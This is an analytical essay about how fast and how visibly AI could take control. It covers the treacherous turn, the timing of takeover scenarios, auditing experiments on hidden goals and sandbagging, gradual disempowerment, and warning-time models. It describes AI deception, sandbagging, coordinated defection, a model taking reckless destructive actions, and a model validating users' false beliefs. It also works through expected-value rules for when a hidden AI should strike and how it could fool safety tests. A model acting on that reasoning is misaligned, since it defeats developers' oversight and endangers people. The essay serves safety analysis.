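In Bostrom's treacherous turn, an AI cooperates while it is weak, and cooperates more as it gets smarter. Once it is strong enough, it strikes "without warning or provocation". It then forms a singleton, a single power at the top of the world order, and starts directly reshaping the world to suit its final values, the goals it pursues for their own sake.

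The online forum LessWrong uses a narrower definition than Bostrom's in *Treacherous Turn*, where the AI "has been pretending to be aligned due to its relative weakness". Bostrom's definition covers only the AI's behavior, so it also includes an AI that cooperates sincerely before it turns.

### Why a misaligned AI would cooperate first

An Alignment Forum entry also called *Treacherous Turn* gives two reasons for a weak AI to cooperate. It can't take what it wants by force, so it gets more by trading with people and being useful to them. It also can't stop its operators from shutting it down or changing its goals, so it may want to seem friendly. Both reasons disappear once the AI is capable enough.

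Here is a simple version of the AI's choice. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt to take over succeeds, *V* the value of success to the AI, and *C* the value of cooperating forever. Assume that a failed attempt is worth nothing, because people would shut the AI down. Attacking is then better than cooperating when:

*pV* > *C*

If *V* is 100 and *C* is 20, the AI gains by attacking once its chance of success is above 20%. With the same goals, it cooperates at 5% and attacks at 30%.

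A patient AI might not attack at 30% either, because its chances could be better next month. Let *r* be the risk that people discover or replace the AI during that month, and *p*′ its chance of success if it gets through. If the delay itself costs nothing, waiting is better when:

(1 − *r*) × *p*′ > *p*

If an AI has a 90% chance of success today and waiting a month carries a 1% risk of discovery, it should wait if its chance next month will be above about 90.9%. An AI whose position keeps improving therefore has a reason to stay hidden for a long time, while one that expects a newer model to replace it soon has a reason to act early.

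For the same reason, good behaviour stops being evidence of good aims. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is misaligned. An aligned model passes a safety test 99% of the time, and a misaligned model that can't recognise the test passes 30% of the time. If the new model passes, the developer should lower that estimate to about 3%.

Now suppose a misaligned model would recognise the test and behave well, so that it also passes 99% of the time. The developer's estimate of the chance that the model is misaligned would then stay at 10% after one pass or a hundred, because the test can no longer distinguish aligned models from misaligned ones.

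Failures can mislead developers too. Bostrom imagines an AI that deliberately malfunctions in an interesting or reassuring way, so that the engineers who study the failure learn the wrong lesson and trust their next system more. The AI might accept being shut down if it expects the next system to have similar goals.

### Is the turn sudden only because the preparation is hidden?

Suppose an AI prepares in secret for eighteen months and then takes over in two days. The public would see an event lasting two days, but an auditor who could read the AI's aims from the beginning would see one lasting eighteen months.

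A treacherous turn may look sudden only because the preparation is hidden. This claim holds only if there is a preparation period, it is long compared with the open phase, and an observer who saw the preparation would not call the outcome sudden.

The premise about length is fairly safe for an AI that plots, since it has good reasons to wait and then finish quickly. But "preparation" may be too strong a word for what it does while it waits. It could spend most of the eighteen months doing its job well until its chances improve. Someone who watched only its actions during that time would find nothing wrong, because the only problem would be its goal.

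The premise about the observer conflates two meanings of "sudden", unexpected and fast. Police who have watched a gang plan a bank robbery for a year won't be surprised by it, but if the robbery takes four minutes, officers on the other side of town will still arrive too late. Similarly, an observer who saw the AI's preparation would find its turn less surprising but might not know when it would come, and the open phase would be just as fast.

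The word "only" is therefore too strong, because hidden preparation explains why people are surprised, but the short open phase helps explain why they can't recover. If the preparation were visible, people would have up to eighteen months to act. If it stayed hidden but the open phase took ten years, they might still organise a defence.

### From a week to several decades

Writers on AI takeover have very different ideas about how long the hidden part would last.

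| Version | Hidden part | Open part | Why the AI stops waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano (2019) | No length given, but AI takes over much of the economy and government in the meantime | A rapid cascade of failures | A war, disaster or cyberattack leaves people unable to recover |
| Yudkowsky (2021) | No total given, but the last week or so comes after people have already lost | Seconds | Extra certainty is no longer worth the delay |
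| *AI 2027* (2025) | Nearly three years | Short, once the biological weapons take effect | People are in the way of the AI's expansion |
| Yampolskiy | Years or decades | No length given | People depend on AI too much to resist |

Christiano's version, in the second half of *What failure looks like*, begins with training. Developers try out huge numbers of possible systems and keep the ones that score well. A system that seeks influence would score well if it understood its situation, because a high score is a good way to get more influence. Rewarding systems that seem nice doesn't necessarily remove influence-seekers, since seeming nice then becomes their best strategy.

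Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems, but he gives one reason to hope that it wouldn't produce them. Developers improve their systems gradually, so they might get one that does roughly the right thing before influence-seeking is sophisticated enough to work.

If influence-seeking systems spread, they look harmless at first. They run profitable services and give sensible policy advice. Occasionally one fails badly, as when an automated company disappears with the money. Eventually so much depends on AI that people could not recover if many systems failed together. A shock such as a war could then set off a cascade in which each failure makes others more likely.

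In this version, many AI systems turn on humans together without a single leader or an agreed date. Christiano, in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, a talk to AI researchers, compares this to a human revolt or coup. An AI that misbehaves alone gets caught because other AI systems oppose or report it. But if each system expects the others to join in, it has a reason to do the same. A war or a few visible failures could change what they all expect. This requires many of the most capable systems to share the same fault, which Christiano thinks could happen if developers build them in similar ways.

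The timing would then surprise even an observer who fully understood the danger. The AI systems wouldn't know the date either, so secrecy doesn't fully explain the suddenness.

The AI in Yudkowsky's version is much more deliberate. In a 2021 exchange with the investor Jaan Tallinn, he said that "slow-motion doom" would be a period in which an AI conceals every hostile act while it raises its chance of success from 90% to 99% to 99.9999%. To people, this would look like "nothing happening until everybody dies in 3 seconds".

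In Yudkowsky's example, people are "already doomed" during the last week, because the AI is almost certain to win and is waiting only to become more certain. That week is part of the lag, since the point of no return has effectively passed. Discovering the plot on the Wednesday of that week would almost certainly not save them.

*AI 2027* has a much longer lag, about two and a half years. Its main AI, Agent-4, is already working against its developers in autumn 2027. Some of them find signs of this while they could still stop it, but in the bad ending the company keeps using Agent-4 despite them.

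The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues in *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking* that decades might mean little to an AI that doesn't age. It could build trust and work its way into energy grids, banks, hospitals and supply chains until people depended on it for essential decisions. By the time it acted openly, they would have little ability to resist.

Waiting that long is risky for the AI. With a 1% risk of discovery or replacement each month, it would have only about a 9% chance of lasting twenty years. With a 0.1% risk, the chance would be 79%. Companies tend to replace their models after a year or two, so one model would have to outlast many successors or pass its goals on to them. But the monthly risk might fall over time as people came to depend on the AI.

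Yampolskiy's scenario also overlaps with gradual disempowerment. If people have become too dependent to resist by year fifteen, the point of no return comes fifteen years before the strike in year thirty, and the AI might never need to strike.

### Turns without a plan

In all of these plots, the AI has at least a hidden goal that an observer might find. Bostrom also describes a treacherous turn in which the AI has no secret plan until shortly before it acts.

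An AI might have the goal of making its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only in ordinary ways, such as giving helpful answers, being good company and making money. It does these things better as it becomes more capable, and everyone is pleased. Then it becomes intelligent enough to realise that it could make the sponsor far happier by implanting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain. The sponsor would hate the idea, but an AI strong enough to do it anyway could act immediately.

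The turn here really is sudden, because the AI was not lying or preparing anything before it had the idea. If an auditor had asked beforehand whether it planned to hurt the sponsor, an honest AI would have said no, and a perfect lie detector would have detected no lie.

The bad goal was there from the beginning, and someone might have predicted where it would lead, as Bostrom did. But there was no secret to discover. The developers knew they had asked for a happy sponsor, and neither they nor the AI had worked out what this could mean for a more capable system. LessWrong's definition would exclude this case because the AI hadn't been pretending.

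If the AI has the idea before it is strong enough to carry it out, it may hide the idea and wait. The covert phase then begins when the AI has the idea, and its length depends on how quickly the AI gains power. A rapid jump in ability could leave people only days to discover the new plan.

Honesty tests done before a jump in an AI's capabilities offer little protection afterward. Developers would have to test the AI again whenever it became more capable, preferably while it was still confined, or restrict what it could do without permission.

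### What auditors have found

If an AI plans its turn in advance, the length of the covert phase matters only if someone can find what the AI is hiding. Researchers test whether this is possible with blind experiments called auditing games, in which one team gives a model a secret and another tries to find it.

In an early example, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers and to keep this aim secret (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, 2025). Three of the four human teams that audited the model found the aim, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

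Human teams can't play the same game twice, because they already know the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Anthropic researchers therefore gave the game to an AI auditor. It found the hidden aim in 13% of its attempts, and often failed because it fixated on an early guess. When the researchers ran many copies and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Four independent attempts would succeed at least once about 43% of the time, so running many copies helped less than one might expect. The copies may have made similar mistakes, and pooling requires telling the right answer from the wrong ones.

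Auditors did much worse when their opponents tried harder. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people could detect "sandbagging", where a model performs below its real ability, so the auditors were looking for a hidden ability rather than a hidden goal. A red team prepared five models, gave some of them distracting habits, and made two of them sandbag. A blue team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to work out which models were sandbagging.

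The blue team classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly accusing all three innocent models. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it got two right, fewer than the 2.5 expected from tossing a coin. Training on one correct worked example was enough to make the sandbagging models show their full ability, but this kind of training sometimes improved the innocent models too, so improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

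Taylor and colleagues directly trained their models to sandbag, which may make the sandbagging harder to detect than if it had arisen by accident. They also had only one blue team, so the result doesn't establish a general success rate.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage work at the company and mixed them with two harmless ones. They didn't train the saboteurs to hide from an audit, which made the test easier. An AI auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts for each model, and a human researcher used them to classify all five models correctly within two hours. Random guessing would classify all five correctly about 3% of the time.

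The AI auditor's scores and reports exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The auditor had almost always flagged sabotage in the individual transcripts, but it lost this evidence when summarising thousands of them. In the terms used earlier, it had detected the sabotage without recognising what it meant. The human recognised it by reading the most suspicious transcripts.

Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test with 56 models, each of which had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests. The models were also trained not to confess. An AI auditor investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right. Its success rate was 35.5% with ordinary conversation alone and 58% with the best tool. On the hardest group of models, its success rate averaged about 22% across tools.

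Ten guesses is a generous allowance. Every model had a hidden behaviour, so the test measures how often an auditor misses one, but not how often it would report one in a model that has none. In some runs the auditor misread a direct description of the behaviour, so better tools wouldn't have been enough.

Other researchers try to make the model itself report what it has learned. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, used hundreds of models with known habits to train a small add-on that makes a model do this. An AI auditor with the add-on succeeded on 59% of runs of the AuditBench test. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues report 53% for the next best tool, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58% for their own best tool, so the improvement may be very small.

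With the add-on, a copy of the model in Marks and colleagues' game revealed 16 of its 52 trained habits, compared with 2 without it. It never revealed the goal behind all of them, which was to get high scores. This result matters most for the treacherous turn because an auditor could have learned a lot about the model's behaviour without learning its goal.

In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (October 2026), Prasanna, Tay and Westover took 14 secret-keeping models from AuditBench and trained a second model, the student, on each one's answers to ordinary chat questions. They questioned the students instead of the original models, hoping that the students would pick up the secret faster than the habit of hiding it.

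When asked directly, the original models admitted the hidden behaviour about 22% of the time and the students about 65%. With less direct encouragement, the rates rose from 4% to 16% and from 7% to 40%. The student figures come from the point in training when each student confessed most, which inflates them somewhat. But a separate AI auditor that didn't know the secrets also did better with the students. Given three answers to the direct question, it identified at least the topic of the secret 78% of the time, compared with 38% for the originals.

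When the researchers repeated the procedure with an innocent original, the students almost never falsely confessed to 12 of the 14 behaviours, but the rate reached 16.5% for each of the other two. The method worked much less well when the student started from a different base model, or when the original had received a stronger kind of training against confession.

All of these experiments used secrets that researchers had implanted in the models. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether success with implanted behaviours carries over to ones that arise naturally. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that implanted behaviours may be easier to find, because narrow training leaves clearer traces inside a model. A bigger limitation for studying the treacherous turn is that, according to Prasanna and colleagues, no test model yet reliably evades audits strategically,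 so nobody has been able to test these methods against the kind of AI that Bostrom describes.

Audits of real models have been more reassuring. In 2025 Anthropic was "moderately confident" that its model Claude Opus 4 had no consistent, coherent dangerous goals. METR reviewed that assessment with access to unpublished evidence. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) again lists "no dangerous coherent misaligned goals" among its findings.

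Anthropic found a milder problem when it assessed Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. The model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve what a user wanted, and measurements of its internal activity indicated that it represented those actions as breaking the rules. This is different from plotting against people, but it suggests that auditors can sometimes detect something in a real model that its actions alone wouldn't show.

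These findings are some evidence against a covert phase in today's models, especially if the models aren't yet good enough at hiding to pass every audit. The strength of this evidence depends on how often the same audits would catch a capable liar, which the experiments don't establish.

### Wouldn't the secret leak?

A plot that involves many copies of an AI over a long time should be hard to keep secret. Suppose each copy has a one-in-a-million chance per day of making a slip that someone recognises. The chance of at least one such slip in eighteen months is then about 42% with 1,000 copies and more than 99% with 10,000.

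This calculation assumes that the copies slip independently. But copies of one model share the same skills, so if one has learned to avoid a certain mistake, the others probably have too. The calculation also assumes that the chance of a slip stays constant, although when developers find a mistake, they train their models to stop making it.

Christiano's warning that fixing small failures may remove the medium-sized ones applies to the treacherous turn. In his example, an AI damages the server it runs on, and its developer gives it a low score. The AI might learn to stop doing harmful things, or to do them only when nobody will catch it. Christiano says it is unclear which lesson training would teach. An AI that learned the second lesson would have no reason to take half-measures, so it would behave well until it could do something too big for people to correct.

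Yudkowsky describes a similar danger. He thought an AI would more likely than not realize that it would gain by taking over before it realized that it should hide this, so it might plot fairly openly for a time. If the visible plotting then stopped, its developers might think they had fixed the problem when the AI had only learned to hide its plans.

But neither argument makes leaks unlikely. Christiano expects that if the problem is real, there will probably be clear experimental evidence first, and he calls these outcomes fairly plausible rather than very likely. Small failures already come out today. *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* (Moon, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI had disclosed more of them. OpenAI said it didn't believe the industry had solved its problems well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer.

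The most likely sign of hidden preparation is therefore a small, odd failure that people could explain in several ways. Developers would learn more from these failures if they kept some out of training and used them as tests. If the model stopped misbehaving on those tests too, that would be better evidence that the problem was fixed, though a model that recognised the tests could still fool developers.

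Leaks may also be getting harder to catch. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. If each copy's daily chance of a recognised slip fell from one in a million to one in ten million, even 10,000 copies would have a better-than-even chance of keeping the secret for eighteen months.

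## Erosion of human control that is fast and unnoticed

People could also lose control through changes that nobody is hiding but that go unnoticed because each one looks like an ordinary improvement to a company, a ministry or a news service. Unlike a secret plot, these changes involve no secret that could leak. Writers usually call this kind of change gradual, but it doesn't have to be slow.

### When measures and goals come apart

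*What failure looks like* explains why AI could make society very good at reaching goals that people can measure over a short period, while leaving it poor at reaching goals they can't. Trial and error works for any goal that can be measured quickly, and AI can try far more strategies than people can. For example, someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try hundreds of messages and count which ones work, without ever learning why. Helping Bob decide whether Alice would build the kind of society he wants is harder, because no quick count shows whether the help succeeded.

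A measure of success can work well for years before it fails. To make a profit, companies mostly have to sell things people want. Christiano expects that as they get better at pursuing profit, they will turn to manipulating customers, capturing regulators and stealing. Lawmakers who want to appear effective can do so for a while by solving problems. Eventually it becomes easier to tell convincing stories, and everyone finds it harder to see which problems remain.

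At first people notice these failures and fix them by choosing a better measure or banning an abuse. As the economy gets more complicated, people can no longer design the fixes themselves, so they use AI for that too. They have to train this AI on some measure of how well it fixes things, so the original problem comes back.

In the terms used earlier, many people in this story have detected a problem without recognising what it is, so their campaigns for reform miss the cause. Experts disagree in good faith, because people really are getting richer and the loss of influence looks much like ordinary corporate lobbying.

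### Institutions that no longer need people

The erosion that Kulveit and colleagues describe starts when institutions stop depending on people, and it can happen without bad measures. People also steer institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company, but Kulveit and colleagues think institutions' dependence on people matters more. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived without it.

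In the United States, pay for work has made up about 60% of the economy for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. A café sells good coffee because its customers have money, and most of them have money because somebody needs their work. If companies replace workers with AI, the workers' pay goes elsewhere, and companies have less reason to make what those workers want.

Governments have needed taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gave them a reason to educate people and listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues point out that governments with large oil revenues often depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. The comparison isn't conclusive, since Norway has a lot of oil and is still a democracy, though it was one before it found the oil.

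Obvious remedies can make the problem worse. A government could keep people out of poverty by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. But people would then depend for their income on a government that no longer needed their taxes.

Familiar statistics might also reassure people at the wrong time. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise early in automation and collapse before it is complete. A worker who judged automation by her pay would think it was going well when it was easiest to stop.

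### Small steps at any speed

Kulveit and colleagues call the AI development they worry about "incremental", a word that describes the size of each step but not how often the steps come.

Suppose *x*, the share of consequential decisions outside effective human control, rises one percentage point at a time. Going from 10% to 90% takes 80 steps. That is six years and eight months at one step a month, about 18 months at one step a week, and less than three months at one step a day.

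A government that measured *x* once a year would see 10%, then 22%, then 34% if the steps were monthly, and people would have time to argue about the trend. If the steps were weekly, it would see 10% one year and 62% the next.

The steps could come quickly because a company can copy an AI as soon as it has the computers, while a human expert takes years to train. Once one company gains an advantage this way, its competitors have to follow. Kulveit and colleagues note that economies, cultures and states "can change radically in a matter of years", and have done so even while they relied on people. They also quote Critch's 2024 estimate of a 40% chance that between 2030 and 2040 people would cede control to AI in a way that leads to extinction. The estimate is a personal judgement, but Critch called this process gradual, so the word can describe a change that takes a decade or less.

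Speed can also make the change harder to notice. Society took decades to become wary of spam, online radicalisation and addictive social media. If AI changes culture faster than people can learn which influences harm them, they may miss dangers they would have recognised with more time.

However, organisations often take years to adopt tools that already work, and laws and contracts make many decisions hard to change. Both are reasons to doubt that a handover would take only months, but they don't show that it would take decades, especially if people use AI to rewrite the contracts.

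### The flash economy, month by month

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* contains the clearest published scenario of erosion that is both fast and unnoticed, the flash economy. It begins when a company releases free software that can negotiate business deals. Developers use it to create automated organisations, which become superintelligent within months.

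| Time | What the automated organisations do | What most people see |
|---|---|---|
| Days 1–60 | They grow from none to dozens and earn commissions on the deals they arrange. | A new digital currency |
| Days 60–90 | They buy computing power, improve their own bargaining and learn to predict human institutions, including the stock market. | Very little |
| Days 90–180 | They set up anonymous news sites, make deals with almost every major company and start building well-defended facilities. | Free goods and services |
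| Months 6–12 | They build free houses, at first 10,000 a day and later 100,000. Many homeowners who might object get cars and yachts. | Cheap housing and good news |
| Early in year two | They get the nuclear powers to disarm, sending armed drones to some leaders. They then cover the land with factories that build more factories. | Worldwide celebrations, then factories everywhere |

Critch doesn't say when the point of no return occurs. On day 90, governments could perhaps still shut down the organisations' computers, but by early in the second year the organisations have armed drones and strong defences, and opposition is futile. The onset therefore probably takes at most about a year.

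The organisations choose the news that almost everyone reads, and most people feel that humanity has "won the lottery". Some religious leaders call it a miracle. Worried officials find it harder to organise a response than they would in a pandemic, because nobody seems to be getting hurt.

This is only partly drift, because the organisations give presents to prevent opposition and hide that they run the news sites. But the sites begin by leaking true information about companies, so a fact-checker would have found little to correct.

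The last stage would be impossible to miss. Each factory would build five more every day, so one factory could grow to about 60 million within ten days if none shut down. By then people would understand what had happened but be unable to stop it.

Critch takes no position on how quickly this could happen in reality. The construction is the least convincing part, because factories need ore, electricity and roads. It is also hard to believe that every leader threatened by a drone would keep it from the public. The early months are more plausible, since they mostly involve software making deals.

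Critch also describes slower versions, in which companies automate their management over several years and reach the same end. The companies stop using ordinary banks, which removes the paper trail, so regulators lose track of them. Lawyers can't easily show that the companies do harm, because under competition law, harm mostly means a worse deal for consumers, who are getting a good one. Neither problem depends on how fast the change happens.

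### Authority that nobody has tested

Nobody can tell from a record of past decisions whether people could have changed them. If a minister approves 500 AI recommendations in a row, the record looks the same whether or not she could have refused one.

The generals in *What failure looks like* learn they have lost control only when their automated army ignores an order. They may panic and respond forcefully, but their response also has to go through automated institutions, so it may fail for the same reason. A commenter on the essay adds that any army that mattered by then would be made up of robots, so people could not take back control by force even if they were united.

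Powers that people rarely use are especially easy to lose in this way. According to Kulveit and colleagues, the possibility of a revolt restrains governments even when nobody revolts, and so does the possibility that soldiers will refuse an order. A government that automated its police and army could remove both restraints during a calm period, without any protest having to fail first.

Suppose a parliament tries to overrule its AI advisers on something important once every four years, and loses the power to do so at a random moment between attempts. On average, it will find out two years later. The one-year handover described earlier could begin and end within one of these four-year gaps.

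A parliament or ministry could test its authority more often by holding drills. For example, it could reject a random 2% of the AI's recommendations and check that each rejection takes effect. However, the drills would block many good recommendations, and passing one would show only that people can still make small changes. A company that accepts a small refusal might fight a large one, and a misaligned AI might recognise the drill and comply. A failed drill would still be useful, because people would learn that they had lost this power before they urgently needed it.

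### Three quick changes that came to light through measurement

Smaller kinds of erosion are already measurable. The three cases here show that a change can happen within months and stay unclear until somebody deliberately measures it. None of them is a catastrophe or shows that one is coming.

Anthropic estimated that Claude led under 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported that the figure was 26% by August. If the share followed an S-shaped curve through those two points, the ratio of Claude-led to human-led work would double about every five weeks, and Claude's share would go from 10% to 90% in less than eight months.

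Two data points are a poor basis for a forecast, and people may have handed over the easiest work first. Anthropic's own models also rated the work. More importantly, people supervised Claude throughout, so the share of decisions outside human control may not have risen. The figures show how fast people can hand over work, which is only one part of losing control.

Anthropic's staff must have noticed that they were using Claude more, but outsiders had no way to know how much. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives this as Anthropic's reason for publishing such numbers. It also proposes measuring how well people oversee AI agents, which would come closer to measuring control.

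Outsiders still see only some of the evidence. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the supporting evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. Even the researchers who saw all the evidence could interpret much of it in more than one way.

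A medical study found a fast change that the people involved could easily have missed. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) reports on doctors at four centres in Poland that had started using AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. In the examinations studied, all done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the AI arrived and in 22.4% in the three months after.

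An individual doctor would have struggled to notice this. If a doctor compared 100 examinations from before with 100 from after, chance alone would produce a drop of six or more nearly one time in five. Budzyń and colleagues could detect the drop because they had 1,443 examinations. Their study was not randomised, so differences in patients or workload might explain some of the drop.

The change in private conversations with AI is harder to interpret. For *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead people to believe false things, adopt moral judgements that weren't their own, or act against their values. To protect privacy, they had AI models classify and summarise the conversations.

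Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude could badly distort someone's view of reality, appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations. Some users believed they were the target of a conspiracy, and Claude agreed with them. Others asked Claude to write their romantic messages word for word, and some regretted sending them (one summary includes the phrase "it wasn't me"). With 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 1 in 1,300 would mean 76,000 severe cases daily.

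Among conversations users sent in as feedback, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, but one possibility is that a different group of users started sending feedback. Users gave these cases a thumbs-up more often than average, so complaints would be a poor way to find the problem.

The study mostly measured whether a conversation could do harm, because a transcript rarely shows what someone did next. More than 95% of the AI classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's, but this is less impressive than it seems because there were only four levels. A classifier that always answered "mild" would have been within one level on every case except the severe ones.

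Sharma and colleagues' definition also helps interpret the Polish study because it doesn't count every lost skill as lost control. Someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS can still get where they want to go. A doctor with a reliable AI may serve patients better than before. The lost skill matters when the AI is unavailable or when the doctor is supposed to catch its mistakes.

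### Would people resist?

Jedlička argues that accounts like Kulveit and colleagues' include feedback that worsens the loss of human control but omit feedback that would slow it. Resistance from workers is one example. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers did the same in the 1830s. Recently, Hollywood writers went on strike partly over AI. Many workers whom AI threatens today are highly skilled, so they may organise better than the machine-breakers did.

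People might even resist before anything has gone wrong. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Jedlička thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could cause a similar upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", and that this upheaval could redirect or stop the technology before it arrives. This seriously challenges the idea of unnoticed erosion, because people who expect a danger can resist it before they notice it.

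The argument is weaker against a fast change. Jedlička says the mechanisms he describes may take years or decades to work. He also accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before people revolt, and that a revolt could fail. In a one-year handover, a revolt might come too late. Some people would also oppose it because they work for AI companies or have become attached to an AI companion.

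Jedlička is clearly right that people can organise against AI, and they did so while the industry was growing very fast. On November 3, 2026, Americans voted on 41 local measures about data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. They sided against the data centres almost every time, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026).

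These voters seem to have been objecting to local problems, though, rather than to a loss of control. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution, all of which people can see or measure. A ballot doesn't record motives, so some voters may also have distrusted AI in general. But the votes are weak evidence that people would notice a loss of influence if it came with lower bills and clean air.

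People could slow a loss of control without ever thinking about that risk, for example when a town rejects a data centre because of its water use. But the company could then recycle its water, pay for its own power plant or build in another town. Any of these might satisfy people who worried about local effects, but not people who worried about who makes society's decisions. Christiano expected something like this in 2019, with strong but poorly aimed popular movements for reform.

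### Noticed but tolerated

Some commenters on Kulveit and colleagues' work expect people to see their influence shrinking and mostly be content to let it continue. For example, a town council might publish a list of every decision it hands to AI, and voters might re-elect it as services improve and taxes fall. The town may still end up unable to govern itself.

Better statistics would help people who haven't noticed the erosion, but the voters in this town already know about it. They would need a way to keep control without giving up too much, which is hard when others won't do the same. Kulveit and colleagues warn that a country that limits AI to protect its citizens' influence could fall behind countries that don't. They add that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

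AI companies already hand over some work to AI openly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI, even as it warns that AI capable of designing its own successor could arrive before most institutions are ready. The Decoder reports that Anthropic also wants the world to have the option of pausing, and fears that rare cases of misalignment could become "more frequent but less understood".

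One way to distinguish ignorance from acceptance is to tell people the facts and see whether they change course. If they do, the problem was that they hadn't noticed. People who don't change course may be content, or they may be unable to bear the consequences of acting alone.

Even people who knowingly hand over control can be mistaken about what they are agreeing to. The voters in the town might let AI run the budget because they assume they could take it back, but they can't be sure of that if they have never tried. If they are wrong, they will have seen the handover happen without realizing it was permanent.

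## How speed and visibility together set the warning time

Warning time is the time between when people recognise a danger and the point of no return. It depends on both how fast events move and how much of them people can see. For example, even if voters realised that their town was about to lose control of its budget for good, they would still need time to take it back.

### A simple formula

This model is an illustration with made-up numbers. Let *x* be how far events have moved towards the point of no return, from 0 at the first step to 1 at the point of no return. (Earlier, *x* stood for the share of decisions outside human control.) If *x* rises at a steady rate of *r* per year, the onset lasts 1/*r* years.

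Observers see only a fraction *v* of the danger. If *v* is 0.5 and *x* has reached 0.6, they see a danger of 0.3. They recognise the danger and raise the alarm when the level they see reaches *a*.

The alarm therefore goes off when *vx* = *a*, or *x* = *a*/*v*. Since *x* rises by *r* each year, this happens *a*/(*rv*) years after the first step. The point of no return comes after 1/*r* years, and the warning time *W* is the difference:

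*W* = 1/*r* − *a*/(*rv*) = (1/*r*)(1 − *a*/*v*)

The second bracket is the share of the onset left when the alarm goes off, and speed doesn't affect it. If *v* is no larger than *a*, people get no warning however slowly events move, because they don't see enough to raise the alarm before the point of no return. If *v* is larger than *a*, the warning lasts for a fixed share of the onset, so halving the speed doubles the warning time.

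### Four cases

Suppose the alarm level *a* is 0.2, and people need seven months after the alarm to pass an emergency law and shut down the dangerous systems.

| | *r* | *v* | Warning time | Compared with seven months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow and visible | 0.1 | 0.8 | 7.5 years | Almost seven years to spare |
| Fast and visible | 1 | 0.8 | Nine months | Two months to spare |
| Slow and hidden | 0.1 | 0.21 | Under six months | More than a month too short |
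| Fast and hidden | 1 | 0.21 | About 17 days | More than six months too short |

The slow, hidden danger gives less warning than the fast, visible one, even though its onset is ten times as long. Its alarm goes off only when *x* reaches about 0.95, more than nine and a half years after the first step.

This result depends on *v* being very close to the alarm level. If *v* were 0.22 instead of 0.21, the slow danger would give almost eleven months of warning, more than the fast, visible one gives. At 0.3 it would give more than three years, and at 0.2 or below it would give none. A ten-year onset would therefore usually give people either years of warning or none, rather than a few months.

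Better tests can add a lot of warning time when a danger is slow. Raising *v* from 0.21 to 0.3 adds nearly three years of warning for the slow danger, but only about three and a half months for the fast one. People would need a *v* of at least 0.48 to get seven months of warning of the fast danger. If the onset lasted less than about nine months, even perfect visibility wouldn't give them enough time. They would have to slow events down, respond faster or raise the alarm earlier.

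Lowering *a* to 0.1 would give more than five years' warning of the slow, hidden danger. This has no downside in the model, because observers never mistake a harmless event for a dangerous one. In practice, a more sensitive alarm also gives more false alarms.

### Noisy evidence and false alarms

Measurements fluctuate. A company might find twice as many security incidents in March as in February by chance. Statisticians have studied how to spot a real change as early as possible without raising too many false alarms, a problem they call quickest change detection.

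The standard method is called CUSUM (cumulative sum). Suppose an agency gets one reading a week. It scores each reading by how much better it fits "something has changed" than "everything is normal", and adds the score to a running total. Whenever the total falls below zero, the agency resets it to zero. The scores are negative on average before a change, which keeps the total low, and positive on average afterward, which makes it climb. The agency raises the alarm when the total reaches a set threshold.

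The mathematician Gary Lorden published the central result in 1971. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work, credits him with the first theory of how to keep the worst-case average delay as short as possible for a given rate of false alarms. When false alarms are rare, the shortest possible delay is roughly:

delay ≈ ln(*γ*) / *D*

Here *γ* is the average number of readings between false alarms, ln is the natural logarithm, and *D* is the average score after the change, which measures the information in each reading. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies the result to language models, explains the formula intuitively. The detector has to collect ln(*γ*) units of evidence before it raises the alarm, and each reading supplies *D* units.

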